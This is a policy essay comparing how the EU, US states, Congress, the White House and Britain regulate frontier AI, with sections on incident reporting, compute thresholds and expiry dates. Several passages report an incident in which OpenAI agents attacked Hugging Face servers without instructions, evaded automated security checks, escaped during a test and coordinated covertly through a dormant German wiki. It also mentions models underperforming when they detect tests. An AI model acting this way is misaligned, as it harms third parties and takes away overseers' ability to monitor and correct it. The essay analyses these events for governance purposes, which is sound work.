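The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts most AI by its use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Software for sensitive decisions, such as screening job applicants, counts as high-risk. Before selling such software, its provider has to show that it meets requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. A chatbot's provider mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and the provider of a spam filter has almost no duties.

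A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, so the Act treats it separately. According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to this category if it considers the model just as capable.

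A frontier developer therefore has a lighter burden of proof than a drug company. It can release a model without approval, but must have evidence that it has dealt with the risks, in case the Commission's AI Office asks for it.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, adds that the Office can withdraw a model from the EU market. The rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* give companies some protection by letting those facing a fine see the file and reply to preliminary findings.

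To help innovators, the Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it harms. This could suit a start-up with a new diagnostic tool, but it does little for frontier developers because, as Kaivanto argued, nobody can list the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance.

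### Sixteen more months for high-risk uses

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it described as "targeted simplification measures" (quoted by Cooley, a law firm). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The package also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office got a larger enforcement role.

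The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, as HaystackID points out, though models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. The delay therefore does not prove that Europe has given up on regulating frontier AI.

The main reason for the delay was companies' concern, reported in Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, that there weren't enough technical standards and guidelines to tell them how to comply. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also found that work on the standards was going slowly, and called for simplification that would not weaken the protection the law was meant to give. The Commission originally wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final version fixes the dates instead, which makes planning easier, but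 companies will have the same complaint in 2027 if the standards are late again.

Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the Commission's wider package as a rollback of people's protections. Because of the delay, someone wrongly rejected by faulty hiring software in 2027 will have fewer protections than under the Act's original timetable. The Commission had estimated that missing standards would add €68–204 million a year to compliance costs. Over 16 months that is at most about €270 million, or 60 cents for each EU resident, so the duties would not have needed to prevent many wrongful rejections to justify the extra expense. But they might have prevented few if nobody knew exactly what compliance required.

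The delay also fits poorly with the guidance from 2000, under which authorities should revise a precaution as the science develops. The Commission revised the timetable because the standards were late, and it offered no new evidence that hiring software was safer than legislators had thought in 2024.

### State laws that begin with disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended getting better information through published safety practices, outside checks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It advised legislators not to rely on computing power alone to decide whom a law should cover, and to make thresholds easy to update.

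SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of this advice. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

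New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

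California's and New York's laws do little to slow innovation, but their fines are too small to deter the companies they cover. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while a fine at the EU's 3% rate would be $1.5 billion. Such a company is more likely to obey California's law to avoid bad publicity than to avoid the fine.

### An attack that may not have been reportable

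Incident reports are supposed to reveal events like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack under any of the three state laws.

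All three define a "critical safety incident" with the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. In August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which makes deception easier to argue. The increased risk of catastrophe is harder to establish. A prosecutor could point out that the agents had attacked a company without instructions, but OpenAI could reply that nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

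Arnold and Llerena object that developers have to assess how dangerous an incident was before they know whether they must report it, although reports are supposed to help officials make that assessment. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures even when no harm results, with longer deadlines for less urgent cases. Their proposal seems right for laws whose reports contain little more than a date and a short summary.

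European law has a gap for a different reason. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this duty applies to models already on the market, and that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before then. The model mainly responsible for the attack had never been released. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights.

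Agents communicating through a dormant German-language wiki wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later sent the European Commission a report, but the Commission won't say when. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a deadline of five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the posts did measurable damage, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied.

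The Commission is now testing the limits of its powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says formal investigations could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption.

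If the Commission wins that argument, the exemption will protect developers much less than lawyers had assumed. If it loses, developers will have no clear duty to report accidents that happen while they test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Legislators could close this gap by abolishing the exemption, but that would also affect universities. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's exceptions already fail to account for many ordinary research practices. A narrower fix would require developers to report accidents during research only for models above the systemic-risk threshold, which few universities could afford to train.

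### Washington's unpublished standards

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, and did not get permission for a broad launch until about 8 July.

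*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. A company that has just seen a rival's products taken offline is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

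The Center accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Mythos, but objects that officials finished the framework for these reviews in early August and reportedly refused to publish it. Secrecy is bad for innovation and caution, because a developer can't design a model to meet a secret standard and the public can't judge whether the standard is any good. It also lets a president favour one company over another. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), a group of senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

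Trump's public position shifted back and forth during the autumn. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", but two weeks later he signed the White House accord with the largest AI companies. On 4 October he announced a task force to oversee the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Reuters reported that he said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

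His administration's actions have been steadier, pressing companies to be careful without passing rules. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk at its first meeting and discussed no new laws. One of the task force's leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other failures.

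In December the six companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these promises are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release its next model before the auditor had checked anything.

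### Three bills before Congress

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

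Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set its higher tiers by a company's spending on AI development over three years, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). Spending is a better measure than revenue for start-ups that have raised billions but sold nothing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July version for letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation, which would have made much of the new system depend on one cabinet member's choice.

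Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would bear the burden of proof, much as they already do informally under the Trump administration, but the requirement would be set out in a law that anyone could read. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use addresses the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, though it might not have prevented that attack, because the agents escaped during a test. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim for damages. The bill is the only one of the three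 with explicit limits on pace, as the regulator could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If it became law in January 2027, the evaluators would begin work in the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait". The delay gives officials time to hire staff and write standards, which the EU tried to do too quickly for its high-risk rules, but it leaves the government relying on emergency orders while AI is changing unusually fast.

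### Britain's testers

In 2023, Britain chose to rely on its existing regulators. The medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, the financial regulator handles AI in banks, and each applies shared principles such as safety and fairness to its own field. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it lets people who understand hospitals write the rules for hospitals. But no field's regulator is responsible for an agent that breaks out of a developer's test. The Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but then postponed the bill.

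The AI Security Institute gives governments some of the knowledge they lack. When it reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network, it gave every government better evidence about AI hacking than company statements could. But the British government set it up without legal power to demand a model or stop a release. If a developer refused to cooperate, the institute could do little more than say so publicly.

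Developers have a reason to cooperate with voluntary government testing, because a good result makes their safety claims more believable. A developer that expects a bad result has the least incentive to cooperate, so voluntary testing may work well most of the time but fail when it matters most.

In November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for a global pact, which makes sense for a country in Britain's position. Most frontier companies are American, so a strict British law might only persuade them to release their models later in Britain than elsewhere. A pact would bind the countries where the models are made, but Burnham would need both the United States and China to sign it, and Trump had just told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation.

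### Thresholds that models outgrow

Many of these rules try to protect innovation by applying only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations exempts nearly every start-up, and it is easy to check because developers know roughly how much computing power they have used. But governments are worried about what a model can do, and computing power is only a proxy for that.

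Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose that training a model to a dangerous level of hacking ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today, and that the requirement halves every year. Such a model is well above California's threshold now, but after three years a developer could train an equally capable one with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover it. After six years, it would fall below the EU's lower threshold as well. A developer can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when answering a question, or by training it on a stronger model's answers, and neither adds much to its training total.

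The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, companies will train ordinary models with 10^26 operations, and a law written for a few very large companies could cover hundreds. Lowering the threshold would then cover more models, both dangerous and harmless.

The EU has the best protection against this because the Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and can single out a capable model that falls below it. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to such a model by a simple majority vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. California's legislature has to pass a new law to change its threshold, though it will get yearly advice.

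A threshold based on ability would be more accurate. A law could apply extra requirements to any model that can take over a well-defended test network without help. But somebody would have to test every model that might qualify, and models that detect the test might perform below their actual ability.

### Reports first, limits later

Governments can also serve both aims by asking for information first and restricting development only if the information is alarming. A reporting duty costs little and helps a legislature decide whether to require licences. American states have moved in this direction. California requires developers to publish plans, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

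Incident reporting can fail from the start if nobody agrees on what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives the example of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

A reporting duty may also make companies less open. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter, who warns that badly designed regulations could discourage voluntary reporting. A company might stop looking for problems that it would have to disclose. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena would set a minimum standard for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reports by not looking, and let companies combine or anonymise some reports. The Commission has already said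 that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The later limits are a bigger problem, because none of the state laws specifies what reported findings would trigger stricter rules. A legislature would have to pass a new law, with the industry's lobbyists and super PACs opposing it. It could avoid some of that opposition by including the stricter rules in the first law. If outside investigators confirmed, say, that agents had escaped into other companies' systems three times in a year, the law could automatically require testing before release.

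Even a compulsory test can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework under which a federal centre would have to evaluate a model before release, but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline protects start-ups from endless waiting, but if the centre were understaffed, models could routinely be released before their evaluations were finished. If the law instead required developers to wait for the evaluation, understaffing would keep models off the market. Funding enough testers would be better, and would cost far less than either mistake.

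### Rules with an expiry date

A legislature that is unsure whether a rule is wise can have it expire after a few years. The House draft of June 2026 would have had a federal centre evaluate frontier models for three years, according to Gizmodo, and would have frozen state laws on AI development for the same period. An expiry date makes a mistake easier to correct, because Congress could let the tests end without repealing anything if they found nothing useful.

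Expiry dates also give a rule's opponents a second chance to defeat it, because the rule lapses unless its supporters can win another majority. Under the June draft, a stalemate would also have ended the freeze on state laws, so companies that wanted to keep the freeze would have had a reason to negotiate.

The deadline is a guess about when people will have learned enough to decide. Three years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the tests had worked, so legislators might let them lapse just as models became more dangerous. A compulsory public review six months before the deadline would help, especially if it examined near misses and faults that the tests had found.

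### What regulators learn from companies

When a rule for frontier AI depends on evidence, the developer usually supplies it. Outside researchers discovered the agents' activity on the German wiki, which OpenAI's own monitoring and the AI Office had missed. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. Officials rely on these legal demands when reporting laws don't give them the information they need.

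The AI Office has few people to check what companies tell it. Before the office's powers took effect in August, the journalist Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

OpenAI's changing account of the Hugging Face attack shows why this matters. Two of its staff described the attack at a security conference on 5 August. According to Küsters, they said the monitoring system had not detected the agents' coordination, which an unrelated outage brought to light about two months later. Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI disclosed in a technical report that in late May an internal team had seen models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, and the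 staff on call had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

A regulator who heard only the first account would have asked OpenAI for better monitoring. The second account suggests that OpenAI also needed clearer rules about who must stop a test and when. OpenAI gave both accounts without being legally required to.
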